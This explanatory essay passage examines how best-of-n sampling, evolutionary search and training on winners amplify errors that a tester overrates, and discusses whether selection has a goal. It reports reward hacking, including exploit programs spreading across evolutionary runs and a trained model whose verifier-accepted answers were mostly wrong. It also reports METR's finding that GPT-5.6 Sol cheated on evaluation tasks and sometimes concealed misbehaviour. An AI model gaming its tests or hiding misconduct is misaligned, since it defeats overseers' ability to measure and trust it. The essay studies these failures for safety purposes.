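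Suppose that the target in Dawkins's program is misprinted and ends in WEEVIL instead of WEASEL, so that three characters are wrong. The best of a million random strings matches about eight characters of the faulty target, and on average fewer than one of these is a misprint. Cumulative selection reproduces all three misprints every time, because each generation inherits the matches that raised the score, including the wrong ones. It also gets the other 25 characters right, compared with about seven for the best of a million.

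Oved and colleagues describe a task in which programs had to schedule 300 database transactions. AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent sample, but it scheduled only three of them. When the team counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02. In the worst run on this task, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the score that exploit produced.

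Breeding does not necessarily make a first false winner more likely. If one candidate in 10,000 is a false winner, a set of 5,000 has a 39% chance of containing at least one, whether the candidates are independent or bred. But in best-of-n, a false winner does not affect the other candidates, so if somebody notices it, the runner-up is a separate attempt that may be sound. In an evolutionary run, the false winner becomes a parent, and its descendants replace the sound programs. Oved and colleagues had to drop three runs because all the leading programs were exploits.

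Breeding can also assemble an exploit in stages, if each stage raises the score, whereas independent sampling would rarely produce the whole exploit in one attempt. Breeding may have done this in the scheduling task, since evidently none of the 8,000 independent programs scored nearly as high. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that when systems redesign their own workflows, an exploit ends with the agent that found it unless it is written into the workflow, in which case every descendant inherits it.

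One remedy is to stop suspect programs from becoming parents of new ones. In Vesper, a system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent reads each program that passes the evaluation and flags those it judges don't really solve the problem. This agent is also an imperfect tester, so exploits it misses can still spread. AlphaEvolve uses a critique agent to look for known loopholes before a run starts, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studies how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that exploits were still common.

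### Training the generator on its winners

Developers can also make the effects of selection last beyond a single run. In *expert iteration*, they draw many answers to each training question, keep those that the tester accepts or scores highly, train the generator to imitate them, and repeat with the new generator. In *best-of-n distillation*, they train the generator so that a single answer resembles the best of n. Users then get much of the benefit of selection from one draw.

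If developers repeat this with the same tester, the selection pressure compounds. Suppose training works perfectly, so that one draw from the new generator is equivalent to the best of ten from the old one. The best of ten new draws is then equivalent to the best of 100 original draws. After k rounds of training, a single draw is equivalent to the best of 10ᵏ original draws.

The table shows how this affects a kind of bad answer that makes up one in 10,000 of the original generator's answers and always gets the tester's highest scores.

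| Rounds of training | Equivalent n for one draw | Share of answers that are of the bad kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 5 | 100,000 | almost 100% |

With plain best-of-ten, the share would stay at 0.1% however many queries the system answered. Few operators would draw 100,000 candidates for one question, but five rounds of training apply the same selection pressure with only ten draws per question. Real training is less exact, because the winners may include no bad answers, in which case the model won't learn them, or the model may learn a trick from a few examples and apply it to other questions.

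A pass-or-fail tester produces no such compounding if imitation is perfect, because the first round removes every answer that fails and leaves later rounds nothing to select. But real training adjusts parameters that affect many answers at once, so one kind of accepted answer can crowd out another. Moya and colleagues show that in reinforcement learning with a fixed verifier, the share of accepted answers that are wrong can keep growing, because the larger it is, the more those answers influence the next update.

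The effect on correctness depends on how many accepted answers are wrong at the start. In one simulation, correctness rose along with the verifier's reward when 10% were initially wrong. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when half were.

They also trained a small language model on a task with a verifier that checked only the end of each answer. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and 40% that it would reject. Filtering that mixture with the verifier would leave equal numbers of right and wrong answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were right. When the team audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were right. They had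 designed the task to make the wrong answers easy to produce, so the drop in accuracy is an extreme case, and expert iteration might behave differently from reinforcement learning.

### Selected and pursued errors

If a generator has learned nothing from the tester, an overrated answer is a *selected* error. The generator produced it in the same way as any other candidate, and it was selected because the tester scored it too high. A *pursued* error comes from a generator that has learned what the tester rewards and shapes its answer accordingly.

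Changing the tester helps to distinguish errors that were selected from errors that were pursued. A blind generator would go on producing the same candidates at the same rates, though the new tester might not select the same ones. A generator that pursued a high score would change its answers once it had information about the new tester. Training on winners can produce an intermediate case, in which the model habitually gives answers that the old tester overrated. The model may keep that habit after the developers replace the tester, so a high rate of such errors does not by itself show that the model is pursuing anything.

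The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law applies to pursued errors, because the generator is an agent that acts on the proxy for a purpose other than the user's. This also weakens some of the remedies for overoptimization. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits the tester by accident, best-of-ten returns one about 0.1% of the time. If the generator produces a successful exploit on 20% of its attempts, best-of-ten returns one 89% of the time, and reducing n can't bring the rate below the 20% for a single draw. A penalty for unfamiliar answers may not help either, because exploits are not unusual for this generator.

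There is recent evidence of behaviour like this in a capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on its attempt to measure the model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defined cheating as trying to improve the result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

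The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures, its standard method, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because the model might have completed some of the tasks without cheating. But a scorer that accepted every apparent success would have produced an estimate more than 20 times as high.

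The model worked through long tasks step by step and could respond to what it found, so this was not a test of best-of-n. That ability to respond, along with METR's observation that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment, makes pursuit a more plausible explanation for the cheating than chance. The results don't show whether the model has a general aim of scoring well or a collection of habits from training. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

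Pursued errors can also be harder to find, because a model may hide them. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, but would be more worried if later models showed far fewer, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A blind generator does not try to hide its errors, so finding fewer of them is better evidence that it makes fewer.

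A generator that pursues errors would be more dangerous under best-of-n. Each candidate would be a separate attempt to exploit the tester, and the system would return whichever worked best. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, at least one of 50 would succeed 92% of the time.

### Whether best-of-n has a goal

The selection step might also count as pursuing something. In *Selection vs Control*, an essay on optimization, Abram Demski quotes a 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap is not an optimizer by their definition, because it keeps water in the bottle through people's good design and does not search for anything.

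Best-of-n sampling meets the definition of an optimizer because it searches through possible answers and its tester represents the objective. That objective is the proxy score, so the system counts as an optimizer even when its answers get worse. Whether a system qualifies also depends on where one draws its boundary. When Codex offers several solutions and a person picks one, the selection criterion is in the person's head, so the software alone doesn't qualify.

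Demski thinks this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. In *selection*, a system can try many possibilities, get feedback on each, and output one. In *control*, a system has only one path through the world, and each action affects what it can do next. His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which keeps correcting its course. A thermostat is a simpler example. Neither needs to search through alternatives.

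Best-of-n is a form of selection, not control. It is close to what Demski calls the most basic kind of selection, a filter that accepts some things and rejects others. He considers a filter weak because it works only once, whereas natural selection gets its power from repetition. Best-of-n involves no planning for how to get a high score. If every candidate is bad, it returns the one the tester scores highest, without trying a different approach.

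Best-of-n arguably has a goal, because its criterion explains and predicts what it does. Someone who knows that a tester scores long answers higher can predict that a larger n will produce longer ones, without knowing how the generator works. If the operator reverses the scores, the system will select short answers just as effectively. The system also really searches, since it compares alternatives and would return a different one if the scores were different.

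The case against is that people normally expect a goal to guide behaviour when circumstances change. A person who wants to reach the station will take another street if the first is closed. If somebody removes the winner from a best-of-n set, the system returns the runner-up, but it had already drawn that answer and did not produce it to get around the obstacle. Its selection criterion also doesn't influence how the generator writes the candidates, and it has no effect after the query ends. Having a criterion doesn't seem to be enough for having a goal, since few people would say a machine that sorts coins by size wants large coins.

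The case against saying that best-of-n has a goal seems stronger for a single query. Plain best-of-n is an optimizer in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues define, but "goal" suggests persistence and flexibility that it doesn't have. Demski is unsure how sharp his distinction between selection and control is, and suggests that they may be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. They can also occur together. A chess program has to play one game well, which is control, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible games. The robot that used best-of-n at each planning step worked the same way, with a selector inside a controller. It could respond to an obstacle because each new set of candidates started from its current position, so the case for a goal is better for the whole robot than for any one of its selections.
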